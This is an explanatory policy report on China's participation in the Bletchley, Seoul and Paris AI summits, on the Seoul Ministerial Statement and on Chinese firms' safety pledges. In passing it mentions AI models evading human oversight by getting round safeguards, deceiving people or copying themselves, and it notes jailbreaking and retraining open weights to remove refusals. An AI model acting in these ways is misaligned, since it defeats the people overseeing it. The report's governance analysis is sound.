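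The declaration places its heaviest demand on companies that develop frontier AI. They have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and other measures. Governments "encourage" them to be open, as the context allows, about their plans for measuring and reducing harmful capabilities, but do not promise to enforce the responsibility. The declaration does not require endorsers to test models, let others test them, share information about incidents or stop dangerous projects. It also does not define how capable a model must be before extra precautions apply. Ivana Bartoletti, chief privacy officer at the Indian technology company Wipro, told CNBC she hoped the next summit would bring "real teeth".

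Of Wu's themes, the needs of developing countries appear most clearly in the declaration. The endorsers welcome "development-orientated approaches" and policies that could help poorer countries build up their own capacity in AI. The declaration does not mention chip controls, open models or an equal right to develop AI. China also accepted a sentence that lists the protection of human rights among a dozen or so matters that need "to be addressed", along with fairness, privacy and transparency. This was a small concession, because the sentence does not specify how these matters should be addressed or by whom.

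Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the declaration on 1 November 2023, and the UK government press release of that day also listed 28 countries. Press reports gave various other figures. Henshall counted 29 countries, presumably by treating the EU as one. China Daily reported 27 countries and the EU. The South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023) carried a Reuters report that gave the figure as "more than 25". The list of confirmed attendees cannot resolve the discrepancy, because it includes New Zealand, which joined the declaration only later, and omits Chile, which endorsed it at the time. With New Zealand, the total is now 29 countries and the EU.

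### The second day

On 2 November Wu did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph. Britain said that Sunak met "like-minded senior representatives from governments around the world" that day, among them the American vice president and the president of the European Commission, and did not count China among them. When a journalist asked Sunak why China had been excluded from the final day, he avoided the question and said that he had achieved the outcome he wanted, with China engaged.

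A day later the Chinese science ministry said that Wu had in fact attended a ministerial meeting on the Thursday, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not* (2023). When asked why he had not appeared at the public events, the ministry referred reporters to the British department responsible. A British government spokesperson declined to comment on individual countries' participation.

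The two accounts are consistent if Wu was in Donelan's meeting, which the programme had scheduled alongside Sunak's. The Reuters headline refers to a leaders' meeting, but the ministry claimed only a ministerial one. Wu's attendance at Donelan's meeting would also fit Horsfall's report that Chinese officials attended on both days but were not invited to a public meeting on safety and security risks. His presence on the Thursday does not look like a late concession, since *China takes safety initiative at AI summit in England* (Xing, 2023) had reported on the first day that his delegation had come for both days.

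Wu's rank would not have stood out among the ministers. Japan, whose government also belonged to Sunak's group, sent a parliamentary vice-minister to the ministers' part of the summit, according to the Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo's Participation* (2023). The chairs' notes in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) cover two second-day roundtables that Donelan chaired or co-chaired, one on next steps for collaboration and one on the opportunities of AI. The notes do not name the participants, so Wu's presence at either roundtable can only be inferred, though fairly safely.

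Reuters reported that China may have been absent from the public events because Britain wanted to present a united front, or because protocol excluded Wu, who was junior to the others. Dowden had said the day before that China might not belong in sessions of like-minded countries, which suggests a political choice rather than protocol. Wu's rank explains little, since Britain had invited China at ministerial level.

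Sunak's group agreed a plan for testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, but not China or any Chinese company. The governments accepted a growing role in having outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. They planned to work towards shared methods and standards, and to share results where they could do so securely. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. The plan went much further than the declaration, which made developers mainly responsible for testing.

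On the available evidence, China was left out of the testing agreement, and nobody has shown that it refused to join. Reuters reported that China "did not back" the agreement, and the Chinese ministry would not say why. Reuters's wording suggests that somebody had asked China to back it, but the agreement came out of a session to which China was apparently not invited. In the agreement, the governments planned to work with others that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", and China met the second condition. The participants also said they would look to cooperate with further countries. China would have gained little from the sharing of results, however, because this was meant for countries where a model would be deployed, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer their models in China.

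China did join the day's other agreement. In the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), 29 countries and the EU, which were the declaration's list plus Mexico, agreed to support an international report on frontier AI's capabilities and risks. Bengio would chair the work, and each country would nominate someone to an advisory panel. By February 2024 the panel had nominees from the 30 nations invited to the summit, the EU and the UN, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The report was to summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations, which presumably made it easier for governments that disagreed about policy to take part.

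## China at Seoul in 2024 and the statement it did not endorse

The scientists working under Bengio published an interim version of their report in time for the AI Seoul Summit of 21 and 22 May 2024. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) programme describes the ministers' session on the second day as a meeting of the 30 countries taking part in that report, along with the EU, the United Nations and people from industry, universities and civil society. Twenty-seven of those countries endorsed the session's statement. Brazil, Ireland and China did not, and of these three only China appears on the official list of participants.

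### Two sessions and three texts

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and Rishi Sunak chaired the leaders' session. Its Seoul Declaration sets out general aims, and the annexed Statement of Intent covers scientific cooperation in AI safety. The ministers' session the next day produced the third text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

China could endorse only the ministers' text. It had confirmed shortly before the summit that it would send an official to the ministers' session, according to The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024). CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* reports that the organisers followed the same invitation list as at Bletchley. A Korean presidential official, quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*, said the hosts had discussed invitations mainly among those who attended the British summit. China had attended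 that summit too, so the official presumably meant its leaders' session. If so, the hosts left China out of the Seoul leaders' session largely because Britain had done the same in 2023.

China is missing from the Seoul Declaration because it was not at the leaders' session, so it is a mistake to say that China refused it. The full title of the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) attributes the text to participants in that session, and most of the world's governments are missing for the same reason. So is China's name from the annex, which contains the commitment to a network of AI safety institutes. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) correctly notes that China was not among the countries that made this commitment at Seoul, but they made it at the session China did not attend.

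Beijing might well have declined the Declaration if the hosts had offered it. The full text, published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, calls for cooperation to "protect and promote democratic values" and supports a code of conduct for AI developers from the G7's Hiroshima Process. The Ministerial Statement mentions neither, which made it easier for a wider group of countries to accept. But the Declaration also welcomes the UN General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which the United States introduced that March and China co-sponsored.

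The Statement of Intent is more practical and lists steps its eleven participants might take together, such as sharing information about what models can do, monitoring incidents and building joint tests. The participants present these steps as a continuation of the safety testing plan from the leaders' session at Bletchley. China was therefore outside two successive agreements on testing, though it had not turned down either one.

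Some accounts wrongly say that Chinese representatives signed the ministerial statement. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea’s Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* makes this mistake, although it correctly separates the leaders' session from the ministers' session. The British, Australian and Japanese governments each published the list of endorsers, and none includes China.

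In September 2024 South Korea also hosted a summit on military AI, which adds to the confusion but was not part of the AI summit series. About 60 countries backed its "blueprint for action" and some 30 others, including China, did not, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024).

### The Chinese delegation

UK and Japanese government records confirm that Chinese officials were at the ministers' session. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) guidance lists China among the 20 participating governments. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also names China among the governments present on 22 May. The Asia Business Daily's same-day report, *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT*, does too.

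It is less clear who led the delegation. The Korea Times called the expected delegate a "ranking official", and none of the hosts' announcements gives a name. At Bletchley, by contrast, Wu Zhaohui had spoken from the stage.

A delegate below the rank of minister would not have been unusual. Japan sent a parliamentary vice-minister, who met a German state secretary there. Duffy and Fendorf (2024), in *Cyber Week in Review*, describe the session as a meeting of digital ministers and ambassadors. Overall attendance was lower than at Bletchley, which CSIS attributed to Seoul's billing as a "mini summit" halfway between the British and French summits.

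The programme divided the ministers' day into two sessions. In the first, on AI safety, countries with safety institutes presented their work, and participants discussed the interim scientific report and how to respond to serious risks. The second covered wider effects, including energy use, jobs and disinformation. The UK government said the safety discussions that China joined covered areas for collaboration before the French summit, but it did not say what the Chinese officials argued for.

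### What the ministers agreed

The main novelty in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is a plan for shared risk thresholds. The Bletchley Declaration did not explain how to recognise a model capable of catastrophic harm. The countries that endorsed the Seoul statement planned to identify the points at which the risk from a model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could take a model past them.

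Under the wording about mitigations, a threshold would depend on what a model could do if its safeguards were missing or failed. A model capable of guiding an amateur through making a nerve agent could cross the threshold even if its developer had trained it to refuse. Testers would then check whether the refusals hold up when someone tries to get round them.

The ministers gave two examples of severe risk:

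- **Weapons.** A model might give meaningful help to "non-state actors" who want to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them.
- **Loss of oversight.** A model might evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, by manipulating or deceiving people, or by copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval.

Both examples build on the Bletchley Declaration. It named biotechnology as an area of concern, and the Seoul statement narrowed this to biological weapons and added chemical ones. The Bletchley text also recognised that models may not do what people intend, while the Seoul text describes particular ways this could happen. It refers to a model's "capability or propensity" to evade oversight, so testers would look at what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. The Seoul examples do not include cyberattacks,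 which the Bletchley Declaration singled out.

The weapons example should have been easier for rival powers to accept because it is limited to non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. It does not cover help that AI might give to a government's own weapons programme. Trager's comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty supported roughly this kind of agreement.

The Seoul statement gave governments more responsibility for testing than the Bletchley Declaration, which had relied mainly on developers. The ministers recognised governments' role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their own countries, and their "increasing role" in promoting credible external evaluations of models that could pose severe risks. Sunak's smaller group had accepted much the same role at Bletchley, and the Seoul hosts put it to the larger group.

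The ministers planned further cooperation through AI safety institutes "or other relevant institutions". These institutions would share good practice and evaluation datasets (the questions and tasks that testers use) and work together on guidelines for safety testing. China had no national safety institute at the time, but the wording allowed countries to take part through other bodies.

Chinese regulators were already testing models before release, though mainly for prohibited political content, discrimination and similar problems. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) explains that, under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, a company must register a chatbot and give regulators access to it before offering it to the public. Chinese officials were therefore familiar with having someone other than the developer examine a model, but agreeing with foreign governments on what counts as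 too dangerous would have been new.

### Innovation and inclusivity

Much of the statement is about spreading AI and sharing its benefits. The ministers supported the use of AI in public services, manufacturing, logistics and finance, and wanted small companies, universities and individuals to have easier access to "AI-related resources", subject to intellectual property rights. They encouraged companies to use low-power AI chips and data centres that do less harm to the environment. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada traces the passage on chips to South Korea, whose industry had an obvious interest in it.

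The section on inclusivity is close to what Wu had asked for at Bletchley. The endorsers recognise that countries should share the benefits of AI equitably, and they commit to education and capacity building. They want more joint research with developing countries and seek to encourage those countries to take part in discussions about governance. They also ask that methods for testing models take account of cultural and linguistic diversity, which any country with its own language and models could welcome.

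However, the text does not go as far as Wu did. It does not state that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. The passage on access to resources concerns firms, researchers and individuals, and does not mention governments that restrict what other countries can buy. The text mentions chips only as something to make more efficient.

None of this was a firm obligation. The endorsers "recognize" roles, "plan to" collaborate and have "the ambition" of developing proposals on thresholds before the French summit, the closest the text comes to a deadline. They set no threshold and did not say what should happen to a model that crosses one. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* complained that the statement lacked specifics. The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would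 work together on where risks become severe. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, had made their own pledges the day before.

The UK government called the plan a first, which was fair because countries had not previously agreed to develop shared thresholds for frontier AI. But the statement was a call for governments to start work on a common definition of danger, and a government could have endorsed it without changing any of its laws.

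### Who endorsed it

The British lists of participants and endorsers, read together, show how unusual China's position was.

| Position at Seoul | Governments |
|---|---|
| Listed as taking part, and endorsed the statement | Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United States; also the EU |
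| Not listed as taking part, but endorsed | Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria |
| Listed as taking part, but did not endorse | China |
| Endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but neither listed nor endorsed at Seoul | Brazil, Ireland |

Eight countries endorsed the statement without appearing on the list of participants, so a government apparently did not need to send a delegation to join. Brazil and Ireland were not listed as participants and did not endorse the statement, although the EU, of which Ireland is a member, did. Their absence may reflect a lack of interest or a slow response. Inattention is a less likely explanation for China, because its officials travelled to Seoul and took part in the discussions.

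The statement is also hard to dismiss as a text for America's allies, because its endorsers included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. China often presents itself as speaking for developing countries in debates about AI, but in Seoul every developing country that sent a delegation endorsed a text that China did not. Some of them may have cared more about the passages on capacity building than about those on thresholds, but they endorsed both.

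### The missing explanation

No official seems to have said publicly why China did not endorse the statement. The closest thing to a comment is a note at the end of the UK government's press release of 22 May, which says that Britain looked forward "to continued engagement with China on this work". The note does not mention that China did not endorse the statement, so readers have to infer this from the list of signatories.

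The Korean co-chair, science minister Lee Jong-ho, gave Reuters an interview as the summit ended. Asharq Al-Awsat's version, *Summit Host South Korea Says World Must Cooperate on AI Technology* (2024), quotes him as saying that cooperation was "not an option, it is a necessity", but does not mention China. Both hosts had reason to be tactful, since they wanted to present the summit as a success and Britain had taken a political risk by arguing that engaging with Beijing was worthwhile.

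The news reports that noticed the omission did not explain it. The Independent wrote that China had been involved in the talks but did not sign. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) said China had been present at the ministers' meetings but was "not part of the agreements". Neither said whether the Chinese delegation objected to a passage, lacked authority to endorse the statement, or was still waiting for an answer from Beijing.

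Chinese state media also said little about China's role at Seoul. In the China Daily article *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting*, Yang (2024) named every endorser of the leaders' Declaration, mentioned Zhipu AI's pledge, and noted that fewer countries had taken part than at Bletchley. But Yang mentioned neither the Chinese delegation nor the Ministerial Statement, so readers would not have learned that China had been offered the statement and had not endorsed it. China Daily had covered Wu's speech at Bletchley at length. Beijing does not appear to have published any account of what its officials did at Seoul.

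Analysts who followed Chinese technology policy interpreted the omission as reluctance. Trivium China's *China holds back at Seoul AI summit* (24 May 2024) compared China to a guest who comes to the party but refuses to have fun. That is a reasonable reading of the attendance list, but it is inferred from China's actions, since China had said nothing.

China continued to talk to Britain, one of the summit's co-hosts, after not endorsing the statement. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in Beijing on 20 May 2025, almost exactly a year after the summit, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. The head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department led the Chinese side, which included officials from the science ministry, the Cyberspace Administration and two economic ministries.

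### Experts and companies from China

The British list for Seoul has three Chinese organisations outside government: the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tencent and Concordia AI. All three had been at Bletchley. Alibaba, the fourth such organisation at Bletchley, is not on the Seoul list. Neither is Zhipu AI, despite its pledge.

The fall from four to three is small compared with how much the whole event shrank. The Bletchley list had 46 entries for academia and civil society, while Concordia AI counted ten such organisations invited to Seoul. Two of those ten were therefore Chinese. Tencent was the only Chinese company among 18 entries for industry.

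Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, spoke in the ministers' session on safety. His argument was that nobody can predict how general-purpose AI will develop, and that the stakes are high enough to justify precautions before the evidence is complete. He asked governments to agree on "red lines", meaning risks that the international community would not tolerate, and proposed three steps:

1. Governments would define the red lines together. Tse suggested starting from the Bletchley Declaration and from a recent meeting of leading AI scientists in Beijing.
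2. An international network of testers would look for early signs that a model was approaching a red line, wherever developers were building frontier AI.
3. Governments would agree in advance how to respond when a model crossed a risk threshold. They might require more safety research, assurances from the developer and human oversight until the model was proven safe.

The Beijing meeting had taken place in March 2024 as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series led by Chinese, American and Canadian computer scientists. Its participants set five red lines: autonomous replication, power seeking, help with weapons development, cyberattacks and deception. Three of the five closely match the examples of severe risk in the Ministerial Statement. Tse's third step went further than the statement, which has no plan for what to do once a model crosses a threshold.

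Tse, a speaker from Beijing, argued for something stronger than the statement China did not endorse, at a session that Chinese officials attended. He was speaking for his own organisation, so his remarks don't indicate the government's position, but they do show that some Chinese specialists supported common thresholds. Premier Li Qiang had used similar language at Davos that January, when he described human control over AI as a red line, though he did not say how it would be measured.

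Tse also gave a practical reason to include Chinese institutions in any testing network. He told the ministers that at least one government-affiliated think tank and two government-funded laboratories in China were already testing models for threats such as cyberattacks and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). The published version of his remarks names them as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI. He added that university laboratories were studying whether models could act autonomously and whether they could help people misuse chemistry or biology. He wanted the international scientific report, which his colleague Kwan Yee Ng helped write, to cover chemistry as well, because its section on the misuse of science dealt only with biology.

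## Chinese companies and the safety pledges

On 21 May 2024, the day before the ministers met in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The only Chinese company among them was Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), a Beijing start-up that grew out of research at Tsinghua University and develops the GLM language models. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that the promise of artificial general intelligence brought a "crucial responsibility" to ensure safety.

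### What the companies promised

The pledge is voluntary. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, sets out a procedure for every frontier model a company builds:

1. The company assesses the model's risks throughout its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. It explains how it chose them and monitors how close its models come to them.
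3. It describes the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds, such as changing how the model behaves or protecting unreleased weights from theft.
4. If a model reaches a threshold, the company goes ahead only if it judges that safeguards would bring the remaining risk back below it. If they cannot, it does "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

A company might decide, for example, that it will not tolerate a model that could help an unskilled person shut down a power grid. If its testers find that a new model comes close to that limit, the company can train the model to refuse such requests and test whether it refuses reliably. If it doesn't and nothing else works, the company has promised to keep the model off the market.

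Each company also promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, showing how it had carried out the commitments. Without a framework, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has set thresholds or what they are.

The company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. Zeng Yi, one of the Chinese experts quoted in the British announcement, wanted "interoperable" thresholds that would work across companies and countries, but the pledge does not require this. The pledge also covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company a few months behind the leaders could argue that its models fall outside this definition.

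Under the pledge, the only government with a regular role in the procedure is the company's own. A company should consider its home government's evaluations, seek its views on thresholds where appropriate, and share with it details that are too sensitive to publish. For Zhipu, that government is China's, so the pledge gave Britain and South Korea no authority over the company.

### Zhipu's missing framework

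Zhipu does not appear to have published the framework by the Paris deadline or by mid-2026, although it once claimed that it had. In a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, Zhipu chose the answer "Published & Implementation in progress". The institute repeated this in its record of the Seoul pledges that November. When it asked again for its next report, Zhipu chose "No official Safety Framework published (yet)".

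Zhipu's later answer is easier to believe, since a company has little reason to deny publishing something that would count in its favour. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also puts Zhipu among the companies without a framework. In its 2025 answer, Zhipu may have been referring to an internal document or to the Chinese pledge it had made by then, but it explained neither answer.

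Two more Chinese companies, the large language model developers MiniMax and 01.AI, have since joined the Seoul pledge. MLex (2025) reported that they appeared on the British government's list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. Nvidia and the American start-up Magic joined at the same time, bringing the number of signatories to 20. According to METR, 12 of the 20 have published frameworks, but none of the three Chinese companies has. France's Mistral, the American company Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates have not done so either.

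Seven outside experts gave Z.ai a D- overall in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Z.ai ranked fifth of nine companies, just ahead of Alibaba and above xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all failed. It got an F for risk assessment, the first step in the Seoul procedure, because it offered reviewers little to assess. The index attributed Z.ai's overall rating largely to Chinese regulation and criticised the company's deference to government guidance as "complete passivity" in the face of highly advanced AI.

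Z.ai's survey answers suggest it does more than it publishes. It reported a safety centre with more than ten technical staff. A year earlier, it had declined to describe its safety team. It also said it had a written policy of notifying a regulator if testing showed that a model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk. OpenAI said it had no such policy. Z.ai's answer implies it has set some limit, which would be the core of a safety framework, but outsiders cannot see or check it.

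Zhang Peng has also endorsed a much stricter position than the Seoul pledge. He signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. None of the other eight companies' leaders signed. Zhipu had little to lose from his signature at the time, however, because a ban would first have constrained the companies closest to superintelligence.

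### Export controls and open releases

In January 2025, a month before the framework was due, the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and several subsidiaries to its Entity List. American companies need a licence to supply listed firms with technology covered by the export rules. The department said that Zhipu's research helped to modernise China's military. Zhipu disputed this and, according to the Future of Life Institute, still denies having military ties.

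The listing may have reduced what Zhipu could gain in the West by keeping its promise. But it is a weak explanation for the missing framework, since Mistral faced no such restriction and also failed to publish one. The listing also did not deter MiniMax and 01.AI, which joined the pledge about three weeks later.

Zhipu has made open release a large part of its business. It published the weights of GLM-4.5 in July 2025 and GLM-5 in February 2026, both under permissive licences. The Seoul pledge allows this because it does not mention open models, and its clause on protecting weights applies only to unreleased ones.

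But open release makes the pledge harder to keep, because a company cannot recall published weights. Z.ai told the institute that it had tested its ability to return to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, but such a rollback can only work on systems it controls. Anyone with a copy of the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals, so assessors have to assume that some users will.

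Zhipu seems to understand the problem. It told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had trained its flagship model to excel at dangerous tasks before release, to see how capable it could become. The tests covered biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, persuasion and politics. This is a sensible way to estimate what a malicious user could do with an open model, and OpenAI and xAI said they had not done it for their flagships. A safety framework would have specified which test results would stop the release.

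### The Chinese industry's own commitments

Chinese companies were more willing to make a domestic pledge. On 24 December 2024, 17 of them endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance, a trade body that works closely with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), one of the industry ministry's think tanks. The 17 included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) called the commitments the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken.

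The alliance seems to have borrowed from the Seoul commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found similar promises and sometimes identical language in the two texts. Both provide for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They differ mainly in what happens when the tests go badly.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | AI Industry Alliance commitments |
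|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Assess risks across the model's life | Identify and reduce risks across the development cycle |
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats | Rigorous safety and security testing, such as red-teaming |
| Organisation | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Give resources to dedicated safety teams |
| Transparency | Publish a framework; report capabilities and limitations | Increase transparency and allow outside oversight |
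| Security | Protect unreleased weights against theft and insiders | Broader protection of data, software and hardware |
| Open models | No clause | Appropriate safety measures for open-source projects |
| Research | Risks to society from frontier AI | Frontier safety, especially for AI agents and robots |
| Thresholds for severe risk | Each company must define them | Much less emphasis, according to Concordia AI |
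| Duty to withhold a model | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds | None reported by Concordia AI or Singer |

Under the Chinese commitments, a company that tested a model thoroughly and found a serious danger could take some steps to reduce it and release the model anyway. Under the Seoul commitments, it would first have to show that the remaining risk was below a threshold it had set itself. The Seoul text is therefore stricter, at least on paper. The Chinese text suits the companies that endorsed it better in one respect, because it has a clause about open models, which many of them release.

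CAICT also followed up on the Chinese commitments, asking the companies to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. It wanted to collect good practice for the rest of the industry and encouraged the companies to share their methods for evaluating risk, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks as examples. In July 2025 DeepSeek and other large signatories gave their own accounts of what they had done to carry out the commitments. A year later, the Future of Life Institute still found no published safety framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai.

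CAICT released an expanded version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another government think tank. CnAISDA, the group of Chinese institutions that had presented itself in Paris as China's counterpart to an AI safety institute, hosted the session. The new version added sections on international cooperation and on preventing risks from frontier AI, according to Wang Miao's *China AI Safety Commitments Framework Released* (2025).

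The expanded version is a little closer to the Seoul commitments. Its first commitment is for companies to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines", which resembles a call for thresholds. But "realistic" gives each company wide discretion, and a baseline restrains a company only if crossing it has consequences. It is also unclear how many companies have accepted the new text. The Future of Life Institute lists DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai as having signed it, but according to the launch announcement, research institutions released the text and planned to work with the existing signatories to implement it.

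### The New Delhi commitments

The company pledge at the 2026 summit, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, had quite different terms. Developers agreed to share anonymised information about how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in different languages and cultural settings. There is no clear evidence that any Chinese company joined.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, called the New Delhi text a retreat from Seoul, where companies had promised to define intolerable risks and hold back models that exceeded them. Testing in more languages has some safety value, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Hindi. But a company could do everything agreed in New Delhi without deciding which risks it would refuse to take. The absence of a Chinese signature is therefore no sign that Chinese companies object to restraint,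 and signing would have revealed little about their willingness to accept it.

The Seoul pledge has also lost force. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Zhipu never published such a promise, but the changes by companies that did make the fourth step of the procedure look less firm than it did in 2024.

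### What the pledges reveal about Beijing

Under its pledge, Zhipu would set its own thresholds and consult Beijing where appropriate. The Seoul Ministerial Statement, which the Chinese government did not endorse, instead called for governments to work out shared thresholds. A government wary of negotiating limits with foreign rivals could easily accept the first arrangement but not the second, so Zhipu's pledge is not a substitute for the government's endorsement.

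Beijing seems to have tolerated the companies' participation in the pledge. China Daily reported Zhipu's participation without criticism, and Zhang Peng drew attention to it at a conference in Beijing the following month, according to Concordia AI. Two more companies joined just before a Chinese vice premier travelled to Paris. Chinese companies are usually careful about taking political positions abroad, and the government could have discouraged these three from joining.

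Singer reports that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, but only Zhipu signed. He does not think the others necessarily lacked interest. They may have been waiting for a signal that the government encouraged signing rather than merely tolerated it, or may have seen no commercial benefit.

The alliance's commitments are better evidence of official thinking because the industry ministry guides the alliance and oversees CAICT. Singer points out that the alliance's work in 2019 and 2020 laid the foundations for later Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that happens again, requirements for testing and safety teams are more likely to become law than a duty to withhold models. He suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to a government trying to reassure technology companies after its crackdown on the sector. This is a plausible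 reason for caution at Seoul too, although the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration may have had concerns other than economic policy.

Singer also argues that Chinese authorities often prepare to accept an international idea by first launching a domestic version of it. The July 2025 "baselines" fit that pattern. They are vaguer than the thresholds Zhipu accepted at Seoul but come from institutions much closer to the state.

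## China at Paris in 2025

China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing to Paris, a much more senior delegate than Wu Zhaohui, whom it had sent to Bletchley. Zhang also sat on the Politburo, which consists of the Communist Party's 24 top officials. Three days before the summit, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that he would attend as "President Xi Jinping's special representative" (*President Xi Jinping’s Special Representative and Vice Premier of the State Council*, 2025). The title placed him among the leaders, and Wu had held no such title at Bletchley.

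Zhang's portfolio covers industry, information technology and workplace safety. Geopolitechs' *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit* lists his visits to factories and AI companies in 2023 and 2024, where he usually urged manufacturers to adopt AI. He suited a summit where the French host wanted to talk about investment.

### The groundwork with France

France had secured China's attendance nine months earlier, during Xi's state visit in May 2024, when he and Emmanuel Macron issued a ten-point joint statement on AI and global governance. China offered to attend the French summit and help prepare it, and invited France to the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, according to Global Times' *China, France release joint declaration on AI governance, agreeing to work closer* (2024). Xi's visit ended two weeks before the Seoul summit, so China had already agreed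 to attend the next summit when it declined to endorse the Seoul Ministerial Statement. It is therefore unlikely that China was losing interest in the series.

The joint statement also covered much of what governments would later endorse in Paris. The full Chinese text discusses the digital divide, AI capacity in developing countries, linguistic diversity and the future of work. It mentions "potential and existing risks" but gives few examples. Xinhua's *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports in English that Xi and Macron wanted to build on work at the United Nations and to respect "sovereignty and fundamental rights", a phrase that allowed Beijing to stress sovereignty and Paris to stress rights.

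Paris drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had capped Bletchley at 100 people from 30 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Leaders still had their own session on the second day, but France did not reserve it for allies. Zhang appears in the group photograph with the heads of state and government, while Wu was missing from the one at Bletchley.

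China's part in the preparations is less clear. A steering committee of about 30 countries and institutions advised the hosts, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025). A separate governance working group with 29 states met for seven months. Neither government seems to have published what China contributed.

### Zhang's speech and his meeting with Macron

Zhang spoke on 10 February, the first day of the summit. Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025) reports that he offered to work with other countries to promote development, safeguard security and share achievements in AI. He also mentioned Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, called for AI "for good", and invited software developers to a conference in Shanghai later that month. CGTN's *China calls for common development, security in field of AI* (2025) also reports an invitation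 to that year's World AI Conference.

The Chinese summaries do not mention catastrophic risk or chips. Wu had at least called for human control over AI. Ding Xuexiang, who outranks Zhang, had been blunter at Davos three weeks before Paris. According to Concordia AI, he described unchecked competition in AI as a "gray rhino", a probable danger that people neglect, and said that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work.

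On the day Zhang spoke, a foreign ministry spokesperson in Beijing told reporters that China opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicising trade and technology. *Vance stakes claim to US leadership in AI* (Garver, 2025) quotes the same official as saying that AI should be open-source and more accessible to all countries.

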